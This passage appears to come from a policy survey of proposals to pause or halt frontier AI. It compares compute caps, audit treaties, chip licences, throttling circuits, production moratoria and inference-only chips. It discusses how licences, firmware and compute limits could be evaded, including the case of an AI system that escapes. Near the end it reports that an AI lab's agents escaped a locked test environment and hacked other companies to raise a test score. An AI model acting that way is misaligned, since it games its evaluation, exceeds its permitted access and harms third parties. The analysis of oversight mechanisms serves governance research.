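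Miotti (2026) has since offered an answer, though not to Giftson directly, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That should persuade governments that already believe in the danger, but a government that expects to control superintelligence and fears that a rival will build it first would need another reason to sign.

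PauseAI also wants a ban, but defines it by a model's size and capabilities. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause covered any model that had more than a trillion parameters (another name for weights), took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, or looked likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) asked instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the limits on parameters and FLOP, but its capability test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rather than a comparison with GPT-4.

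The new wording is more precise, although a developer would still have to predict the score before training the model. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a fixed score, so the MMLU criterion would apply to smaller and smaller models, while a fixed FLOP limit would allow more and more capable ones. Using both would stop some of the models that a FLOP limit alone would allow, but it would eventually ban models that few people would call dangerous.

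PauseAI's plan for a worldwide pause requires a treaty and an international agency. The agency would have to approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as an example threshold, a thousandth of the size at which the pause applies. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, and examine financial records. The pause would forbid training general AI unless somebody could guarantee its safety. PauseAI calls the pause temporary, but accepts that making AI safe may be impossible, in which case it says governments should never allow such training.

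PauseAI also changed its mind about how to get the treaty. Its 2024 proposal relied on an international summit and called for every member of the United Nations to sign. By February 2025 three summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI asked for a faster process that no single country could veto. It also said that the involvement of both the United States and China was crucial. These demands conflict, because a country whose participation is essential can block the treaty by staying away.

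The April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal (PauseAI, 2026) would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, if they objected to its instructions or values. Solving the technical problem would therefore not be enough to end the restrictions. This version keeps the earlier proposals to limit both the publication of more efficient training methods and improvements in computing hardware. PauseAI explained in 2025 that without such limits, it might become possible to train a superintelligence on a home computer.

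PauseAI concedes that a badly designed pause can backfire, which is the usual objection to pausing. If a single country stops, its competitors may catch up. PauseAI therefore wants a global pause, because it doesn't expect countries or companies to give up their advantage for long while others continue. Yet it also urges individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, even though their competitors might then catch up.

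### A cap above the frontier

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) worries about a narrower set of systems than PauseAI does, those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and especially superintelligence. Developers could still build what he calls "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack this combination and stay under human control. He proposes compute accounting, hard caps on compute, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and regulation that tightens as the risk rises.

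The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give a worked example with caps of $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for inference. The inference cap limits how fast a single AI system can run, and reaching it would take about 50,000 H100s at their top 8-bit speed. Few other plans limit this speed. Aguirre includes the inference cap because a system that thinks much faster than people could become impossible to supervise, even if its training stayed below the training cap.

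In the example, the US government would first ask every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. It would press other countries to do the same, and could lift the American pause if they refused. Within about a year, it would require companies to register training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP and chipmakers to add controls to their hardware and software. Clusters capable of $10^{18}$ FLOP per second, or about 500 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. An international agreement and an agency to verify it would come later.

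So the prohibition would start before anyone could verify compliance. A cap above every known training run would not have required anybody to abandon work under way in early 2025, and the government would use the time before developers reached the limit to build the controls. But this advantage shrinks as training runs grow, and a government that adopted the same cap after developers had passed it would face much more resistance.

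A developer could understate its compute by training a large model, using it to write training data for a smaller one, and reporting only the smaller run. Keep the Future Human adds the compute that went into the larger model to the smaller model's total. A model that took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train would go over the cap if its training data came from another model that took slightly more. Failed experiments would not count if people had decided to discard them. Inspectors would therefore need a history of how each model was made, as well as a record of what the chips did.

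Below the caps, developers would be more liable for harm. Anybody who built or ran a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be *strictly liable*, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness. Each responsible party could have to pay for all the damage, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape strict liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow, or by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. This gives companies a reason to build less dangerous systems without a regulator having to approve each one. It does little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, or one that left no court to hear the case.

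Before training a model strong in all three respects, a developer would also need approval for a safety plan. Before deploying it, the developer would have to guarantee limits on the risk and include a kill switch that nobody could remove. Any model above either cap would remain banned until countries agreed to lift the cap.

Aguirre raises the main objections to his caps himself. Faster chips would bring smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, under the rules. People would worry about privacy and surveillance. More seriously, better algorithms could make the cap too high. He cites research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would match what a run at the cap could originally achieve after

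$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{27} / (5 \times 10^{26}))}{\ln 2.5} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.76\ \text{years},$$

or about nine months. Aguirre's answer is that the international agency could lower the cap, and that governments might eventually have to regulate capability or risk instead. Lowering it would be a good deal harder than setting it, since companies would by then have built products and data centres around the old limit.

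He has a better reply on privacy, which is that the monitoring would apply to a small fraction of hardware and could record how much computing takes place without giving inspectors access to the data or the models. He also thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version. MIRI is much less confident and gave controls built into chips a low grade.

### Machinery first

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would require every developer above a compute threshold to submit to audits. It would pause only models whose risks the auditors find unacceptable, rather than ban large models in advance. They would have the AI safety institutes set the threshold and decide how to calculate and revise it. Ideally, they want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and they say it could not be effective without the United States and China.

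Much of the preparation could start without a treaty. Governments could require audits of developers' security and management, as they do in other dangerous industries. Cloud providers could check their customers and report how much compute each uses. Companies could report harm caused by AI, and the public could have a way to report it too. Scholefield and colleagues think incident reports are important because people may support stronger rules only after seeing concrete harm. Research on thresholds, model tests and controls in chips would continue in the meantime.

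Once the treaty was in force, public auditors would examine models during training, at intervals the institutes had approved. They would have access to at least some of a model's inner workings, because testing a model only by asking it questions can miss dangerous abilities. Accredited private firms could handle the security and management audits. Inspectors would look for undeclared projects using sales records, customs data, satellite images and visits. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally hardware controls.

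Several earlier proposals let an international laboratory train models that no one else may train. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exception. Under their proposed treaty, a joint project would have to pass the same audits as a company, which seems sensible if the danger comes from the model rather than from its owner's motives.

The treaty's greatest difficulty is that it depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. The British institute has warned that its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result. They also cite Righetti's argument that failing a test for a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is evidence that it is dangerous. A model may, for instance, answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.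 Righetti wants tests that policymakers would find convincing, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

Scholefield and colleagues would combine model tests with other audits and with safety cases, in which developers must show that the risk is low. They expect the rules to change as testing improves. That makes the treaty adaptable, but the first auditors would still have to make very consequential decisions with immature methods. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify what auditors should do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in a new science.

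They give more thought than ControlAI's brief to why countries would join. They point to research that found treaties on trade and finance more effective than other kinds, particularly when they include enforcement. Countries could therefore restrict trade in AI products with those that do not meet the standards. Sharing the benefits of AI could attract countries that have no frontier developers of their own. These incentives might not persuade a superpower that saw AI as the key to military dominance, but they could make it easier to bring in other countries.

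The "Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues describes in more detail what enforcement would require. It combines eleven mechanisms. Five would control chips, their connections or the models trained on them. These range from licences that a firmware update could deliver within about a year to tamper-proof modules that need several years of research. Another four would trace equipment, chips and customers, and the remaining two would limit how many chips factories make and who can buy them abroad.

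Governments would start tracing chips before they were made, by keeping a register of critical supplies, including the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the pure gases and specialised lenses used in manufacturing. Factories would report how many advanced chips they made and where they sent them. Each chip would have a cryptographic identifier and a record of its owners, location and declared use. Cloud providers would verify large customers and the purpose of their projects, much as banks check their customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 as evidence that governments can punish serious failures to carry out such checks.

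They model limits on chip production on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances, which the agency sets according to expected legitimate demand. Governments could give each chipmaker a quota and tighten it if the danger grew. Export licences could limit the type and number of chips each buyer received. These controls would slow the growth of compute, but they would not by themselves stop anyone from training a large model on chips already in a data centre.

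The authority would begin the pause by refusing to renew the licences of chips above the threshold. Those chips would stop or slow down once they had used their allotted compute, and the mechanism could work without an internet connection. Nearly everything the paper proposes would therefore have to be in place before the halt, which could then be a fairly simple administrative decision. In that respect, the plan is closer to MIRI's idea of an off switch than the campaign groups' bans are.

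The mechanisms that could be built soonest are also the easiest to evade. A government or another well-resourced owner might tamper with the firmware or forge licences, and a developer could divide a large run into pieces that each stayed below a limit. Limits on the connections between chips are also becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research that achieved comparable model performance with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed between chips. They say governments should use these limits only together with measures that track total compute. That is reasonable, but the versions hardest to tamper with need years of research. A pause mechanism built in a year might restrain companies but give rival governments little confidence in each other.

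### What would happen to one very large training run?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, had published no estimate for a training run larger than $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by September 2025. Suppose that a developer wanted to repeat a run of that size. With 100,000 H100s working at half their top 8-bit speed, it would take

$$t = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 5.1 \times 10^6\ \text{seconds},$$

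or about 58 days. The plans would treat it very differently, as the table shows. The MIRI row gives the limits in its draft agreement.

| Plan | Relevant limit on training | Size of the run compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP | 500 times | Prohibited |
| PauseAI, February 2025 | Pause above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 50 times | Prohibited unless somebody can guarantee safety |
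| ControlAI | Licence above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 50 times | Allowed with a licence, if the model respects the four prohibitions |
| Keep the Future Human | Ban above $10^{27}$ FLOP | Half | Allowed after registration, with possible strict liability and safety approval |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit threshold set by the safety institutes | Depends on the threshold | If covered, allowed under audit unless the risk is unacceptable |
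| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No fixed limit; $10^{25}$ FLOP is a typical figure in regulatory proposals | 50 times the typical figure | Blocked if governments chose that figure for the pause |

ControlAI campaigns for a treaty against superintelligence, yet the national regulator it proposes could license a training run 500 times larger than MIRI would allow anyone to carry out. This is because MIRI limits scale itself, while ControlAI would let a developer continue at a large scale if the regulator is satisfied with the developer's precautions and the model lacks the prohibited capabilities. Miotti's earlier treaty was much stricter, and the same run would be 500,000 times its cap.

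Aguirre would allow the run, but it would use five times the $10^{26}$ FLOP limit for the compute exemption. If the system was autonomous, general and intelligent, the developer would therefore face strict liability unless another exemption applied. The developer also could not run the finished model on the whole cluster at full speed as one connected AI system, because the cluster's top speed of about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second is twice the inference cap.

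Nobody could avoid the rules by repeating the run on a small cluster. It would take about 1,000 years on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. A cluster at ControlAI's licensing threshold would need more than 300 years, even if it sustained half its top speed.

Newer runs may also have exceeded Aguirre's cap. William Fithian's estimate of the chips and time used to train GPT-6 Astra implies roughly $1.0$ to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, if each chip did as much work as the H100s above. The true figure could be considerably different, depending on which chips were used and how efficiently they ran. If the estimate is about right, the cap would now prohibit a model already on sale, although it would not have stopped anyone in early 2025.

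### The components compared

The table separates what each plan would build or regulate before a halt from what the halt would impose. In Aguirre's example, the ban comes before most of the preparation.

| Stage | Component | ControlAI | Aguirre | PauseAI | Scholefield and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Control of training | Licences and shutdown procedures | Registration; safety approval for the riskiest models | Agency approval above a set size | Audits during development | Renewable compute licences |
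| Preparation | Control of hardware | Tracking and customer checks | Compute reports and remote permission | Chip tracking and inspections | Customer checks, sales records and inspections | Registers from chip equipment to end user |
| Preparation | Limits on chip supply | None in the brief | Export controls on countries outside the agreement | Possible limits on better hardware | None recommended | Production quotas and export controls |
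| Preparation | Consequences for developers | Loss of licences, deletion of systems, prosecution | Strict and personal liability | Liability for crimes committed with their models | Enforcement by member states | Fines and loss of access to compute |
| Halt | What stops | Systems with any of four prohibited features | Training or inference above the caps | General AI without guaranteed safety | Models with unacceptable risk | Training above a compute threshold |
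| Halt | When it ends | *A Narrow Path* aims for at least 20 years of safety | When countries agree to lift the caps | When AI is safe and under democratic control, possibly never | No fixed date | No fixed date |

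## How could chips themselves make a halt possible?

Besides registering chips, inspecting data centres and licensing developers, governments could change the chips themselves or control which ones factories make. A chip might need a renewable licence to keep working, or contain circuits that slow it down on command. Governments might stop the production of AI chips altogether, or replace chips that can train models with chips that can only run them.

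These designs differ in how they deal with chips people already own and in how long new hardware would take to reach data centres. Some could be in place before anyone decided to halt, while others would themselves begin the halt.

### Why the supply is easy to stop

Factories use light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced AI chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One machine travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* gives the price as $200 million. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at $400 million and points out that sales of that size are much easier to trace than $40,000 sales. Anyone building a rival machine would first have to develop cutting-edge lasers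 and optics, and governments could watch those supply chains too.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* attributes TSMC's position to knowledge held by its team as a whole rather than by any single employee. China has come closest to making everything at home, Fithian told Nautilus, but it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still imports other components.

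AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data, and *advanced packaging*, which joins the two. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, reports that the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the production of advanced processors. Restricting this memory and packaging would therefore mostly affect AI, while closing the most advanced factories would hurt many industries unrelated to AI.

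So few factories make AI chips that new ones are considerably easier to track than those already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A way of making chips without huge factories would remove that advantage, though the paper calls this possibility speculative.

PauseAI says ASML's chipmaking machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Using them would stop the supply of new chips, but every existing data centre could go on training, so PauseAI is too optimistic when it says that the pause button is in some ways already built. Export controls have a similar gap because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) puts it, they govern acquiring hardware and not operating it.

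### Chips that need a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called *security blocks* into each new chip. Each block would do a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only with recent permission from an authority. The authority could halt the chip by no longer giving permission, so it would not need to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a shielded chip in an unknown location.

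The process has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so it refuses to work.
2. The block generates a *nonce*, a number it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the authority.
3. The authority signs the nonce with a secret key. The signature serves as a licence, and the owner returns it to the chip.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
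5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret to steal. An old licence would not work again unless the block happened to generate the same nonce twice. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where every block receives two licences a day for five years. With nonces of 128 bits, the chance that a new one matches any of the earlier ones is about

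$$\frac{10^6 \times 10^3 \times 2 \times 5 \times 365}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-26}.$$

Petrie gives $10^{-25}$, because the paper overstates the number of licences by a factor of ten, but both figures are negligible.

The blocks would also take up very little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add only

$$\frac{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^4}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\%.$$

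The main defence is the large number of blocks. An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A laser pulse or a sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a security check, but it would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of edits per chip, on features smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve.

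Petrie would mix several kinds of block in each chip, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. An attacker who had recorded about 100 licences might know half of the secret and have to guess the other 25 bits needed for a new licence, which would take about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, attempts. If the block made the attacker wait a second between attempts, forging one licence would take about a year.

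The keys are a more obvious target than the chips. A thief who copied them could license every chip, and someone who destroyed them could permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

Licences would last for days so that a network failure didn't shut down data centres, but this would also slow a real halt. A few days' delay hardly matters for a treaty, though it could matter a great deal if an AI system had escaped. The authority would at least know the most that each chip could still do, because each licence allows a set number of operations. An owner could extend the final licence only by computing more slowly.

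The design does not let the authority see what a chip is doing, and Petrie leaves the decision to grant a licence outside the paper's scope. An authority that wanted to stop training but allow inference would need another way to tell them apart, or it could only switch the chip off entirely.

It is also unclear how well the blocks would resist a government. Petrie designed them mainly against a private group spending perhaps $1 billion to unlock more than 10,000 chips in secret. A state openly trying to unlock its own chips would be harder to stop, since it might have helped to design or make them. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. But an agreement between the United States and China would have to hold against such a state, and Petrie supports the defences with arguments about the design, not results from attacks on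 real chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical", which is consistent with MIRI's low grade for it.

Chips already sold would have no security blocks, but in earlier work Petrie and colleagues proposed a version that uses firmware and chips' existing security hardware. It would be the fastest to introduce, but an attacker might need to break only one component. The embedded version would take years to design and manufacture, and Petrie expects new chips to take even longer to displace the old ones, so governments would have to order it well before they wanted to use it. Of all the designs here, the embedded version is the closest to halt readiness, since its chips would work normally until the authority stopped renewing their licences.

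### Chips that slow down

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip down rather than switching it off, because switching it off stops everything on it, including work that has nothing to do with AI. They are mainly worried about an AI system that its operator cannot trust. Slowing the system down gives people time to investigate whether it is dangerous.

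The proposed controls act on the chip's memory. Three of them target the L2 cache, a small, fast store for data that the processor will soon need. They can shrink the cache, delay its responses or limit how much data it delivers. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside the processor's cores. All four adapt methods that chip designers already use, and they add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

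Ma and colleagues tested the controls in a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. They used calculations typical of language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, and looked separately at the two phases of inference. In *prefill* the model reads the user's prompt, and in *decode* it writes the answer piece by piece. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its normal capacity slowed prefill by 80% and had almost no effect on decode. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed decode by 80% and left prefill almost unchanged. The speed settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an A100.

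Some other changes were less useful. Slowing the clock for the chip's internal connections cut prefill speed by 87%, but clock changes affect many kinds of work at once. Shrinking the cache in a different way cut prefill speed by 71%. Ma and colleagues rejected that method because performance did not fall steadily as the cache got smaller.

A throttled chip can still train a model. An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, so the 58-day training run from the previous section would take 290 days, or the same 58 days on five times as many chips. Even that much delay depends on training slowing as much as prefill did. Both process a lot of text at once, but the tests covered only inference. They also took place in a simulation, and Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the circuits, even with physical access to the chip, which is far too optimistic for a dispute between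 governments.

The throttle also needs a trigger, which could be a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. A detector would require better methods for understanding what a model is doing, and Ma and colleagues recognise that an AI system or a hostile owner might try to block a message. Petrie's licence avoids the second problem because blocking the licence also stops the chip. A designer could combine the two approaches by making chips run slowly by default and requiring a licence for full speed. Only new chips would have these controls, so throttling has the same long delay as Petrie's security blocks.

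### A moratorium on chip production

MIRI's *Chip Production Moratorium*, one of the plans in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would stop factories from making AI chips but leave existing chips alone, so nobody would have to find or confiscate them. The plan requires no new hardware, and governments would deal with a small number of factories, where their control is strongest.

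But the moratorium alone would not halt training. It would fix the number and speed of the world's AI chips, but a developer could still buy chips from a competitor, switch chips from inference to training, or run training for longer. Better algorithms would also get more out of the same hardware. *AI Breakout Time* likewise treats control of the supply chain as only part of a pause, and proposes separate monitoring of existing chips.

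The case for a moratorium is stronger once a halt on training is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which the United States and China declare their compute and inspectors audit their data centres, but both countries keep acquiring chips. The agreement becomes more fragile as their compute grows, even if neither country breaks it. With more compute, a country that starts cheating can reach the level of AI development at which training was halted sooner, which leaves the other less time to notice and respond.

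Suppose that a government could secretly divert 100,000 chips at the beginning of the pause, and that this number doubled every year as its data centres grew. The 58-day training run would take

$$\frac{58}{2^3} \approx 7\ \text{days}$$

after three years. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss it. Under a moratorium the same run would still take 58 days, unless algorithms had improved.

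Unlike a limit on training, a moratorium would prevent AI companies from expanding their services to meet demand and from replacing chips that failed. Chipmakers would lose a large business even if every country followed the rules. Governments could prepare by monitoring factories and agreeing on which chips to ban, but they could not impose the moratorium itself in advance and wait to see whether they needed it. The Real Artificial Intelligence wants to go further and dismantle the factories, which would make the decision far harder to reverse.

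### The hardwired pause

Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, the three Berkeley professors who wrote the Mint article, are among the academics behind the hardwired pause, which is meant to stop training while still allowing new hardware for inference. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making *inference-only chips*. Once enough of these were available, governments would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

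Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards. In one version, the weights and structure of an approved model are built into the circuit, so nobody can load a different model onto the chip.

Such chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built into it. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while using about 200 watts. Nobody had independently tested these figures when AI Central wrote about them. The model has only eight billion parameters, and at the same density, a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips of that size.

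The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If larger versions could also do without them, governments could restrict the memory and packaging that today's training chips need while still letting factories make inference chips. This restriction would be easier to check than a rule that required inspecting the circuits of every new chip.

The transition would be the most difficult period, because inference-only chips would take time to produce in large numbers and until then the world would depend on chips that can train models. Fithian says inspectors would have to register the vast majority of these chips and verify that they were not being used for training, with tools that are still under development. He thinks tax and sales records would reveal most of the chips. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which would make it very hard for anyone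 there to cheat on the necessary scale. But the Mint article concedes that countries might not sustain the pause unless the census of existing chips was complete enough.

Some training would continue in what the article calls scientific preserves, internationally governed facilities where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. The preserves would reduce the pause's harm to science. But they would also keep a stock of the banned hardware in working order, so a host country might be tempted to seize the facility if the agreement collapsed.

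#### How long could it last?

Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. The Mint article says "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Both estimates are for a pause that includes the United States and China. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, which might interest China in joining, but he does not expect one country to pause for the full ten years.

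The estimate is very sensitive to efficiency. If the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the number of chips needed to train it in the same time after ten years is

$$N_{10} = \frac{N_0}{r^{10}}.$$

Taking $N_0$ as 100,000, the lower bound in Fithian's estimate for the GPT-6 Astra training run, gives the following numbers.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed to repeat the run after ten years |
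|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | About 1,700 |
| Factor of 2 | About 100 |
| Factor of 3 | About 2 |

MIRI cites an estimate of a factor of three for recent years. At that rate, a private individual could eventually afford to train a model like Astra. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers test new methods by training models and would have few chips to do so. A cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would also need more chips than the table shows. Still, a ten-year pause looks realistic only if progress slows a great deal or governments retire almost all the old chips.

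Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. They answer that the United States and China would be in a repeated game, in which each has to weigh what it gains by cheating now against what it loses if the agreement breaks down. Monitoring makes that loss more likely. This gives a patient government good reason to comply, but they admit that American and Chinese policymakers may not be patient enough. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might not worry about later rounds of the game.

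#### Is it worth replacing the chips?

Replacing the world's AI chips would be very expensive. MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s implies roughly $3 billion for 100,000 of them, excluding buildings and power. Owners would have to replace working chips with new ones that did less.

The authors reply that states would keep the economic benefits of inference, because the new chips could run existing models very efficiently and owners would give up their old chips only after production of the new ones had increased. They also argue that a pause would make the new chips a better investment. At present, a chip with one model built in soon goes out of date because developers release new models so often, but during a pause the model would stay current for years. They respond to the complaint that all this would slow AI down by saying that this is the purpose.

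Their argument about investment also explains why the chips may not be ready before a halt: companies have little reason to buy hardware tied to one model until they expect a pause. Governments could shorten the transition by paying for designs and trial production in advance, but large-scale production would probably have to wait for the decision to halt.

The pause could also create privileged monopolies. If only a few approved models were available and nobody could train a competitor, their developers could charge whatever customers would pay. The authors want regulation to prevent this, so governments would have to supervise prices as well as chips.

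#### Could people still improve the old models?

A pause on new models may not stop people from adapting old ones. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for *adapters*, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves while its main weights stay fixed. Somebody with a few training-capable chips could train an adapter and use it on many inference-only chips. Training an adapter would take far less compute than training a new model, so it would be much easier to hide.

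Adapters would let a developer repair an approved model, but they might also let somebody else make it dangerous. Holliday says the chips could run only approved models, which would address this risk if the rule covered adapters too. An authority would then probably have to approve each adapter. A stricter design could leave adapters out, but correcting a flaw that testers had missed would then require replacing the chip.

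Holliday also says that a model could not train its successor on inference-only chips. That would block the most direct form of AI improving AI. A capable model could still look for better algorithms, and cheap, fast inference might help it. But it would need training-capable chips to test most of its ideas, which is another reason for inspectors to watch the scientific preserves closely.

### Combining the designs

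The designs could support one another, but the order in which governments introduced them would matter.

| Design | Chips already sold | Time for new hardware to reach the field | Can it be in place before a decision to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off switch | Unaffected; a weaker firmware licence could cover some | Years to design and make, longer to displace old chips | Yes |
| Throttling | Unaffected | Probably similar, since it needs new chips | Yes |
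| Chip Production Moratorium | Keep working | No new hardware needed | Only the monitoring of factories |
| Hardwired pause | Inspected, then retired | Inference-only chips arrive during the pause | Only designs, trial production and a register of chips |

An embedded off switch spreads only as people buy new chips. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year after the switch was introduced, chips without it would make up an eighth of the stock after three years. A moratorium imposed before then would stop the switch from spreading and leave most chips without one. Governments that waited would control a larger share of the chips, but there would be many more chips in the world, including the old ones, and a hundred thousand of the old ones would be enough to repeat the Astra run.

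The hardwired pause fits better with Petrie's design, because manufacturers could put security blocks in the inference-only chips. An authority could then turn off an approved model that proved dangerous. For chips already in data centres, the only built-in control proposed is the weaker firmware licence.

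## What do plans to slow AI down, rather than stop it, ask to be built?

Outsiders wrote nearly all the plans for licensing, slowing or replacing chips, but in the summer of 2026 people who build frontier AI began to ask for something milder. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter.

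### The letter and what followed it

The signatories saw a real risk that, once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Companies and governments might then need more time to improve security and oversight. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the letter, as reprinted by Mowshowitz, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow all frontier AI development together. The signatories requested an international effort that would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They did not specify what the tools should be, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories do not agree with one another.

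The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved that day shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

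OpenAI also backed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it said that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This committed OpenAI to very little. A company can support research on tools for slowing AI without slowing its own development, and if the government has to build them, the company can also wait for the government to act.

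In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators called on the frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify that they kept to it. The legislators still wanted laws and treaties, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

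Dario Amodei proposed three steps later that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of their progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The most detailed proposals for pacing depend on evaluators inside the companies, who can find out how fast a company is moving but cannot make it slow down.

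### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project had published its own plan earlier in July. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, so the American government makes only good decisions in it, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests. The authors do not expect events to go this way, and Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

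#### Declaring the chips

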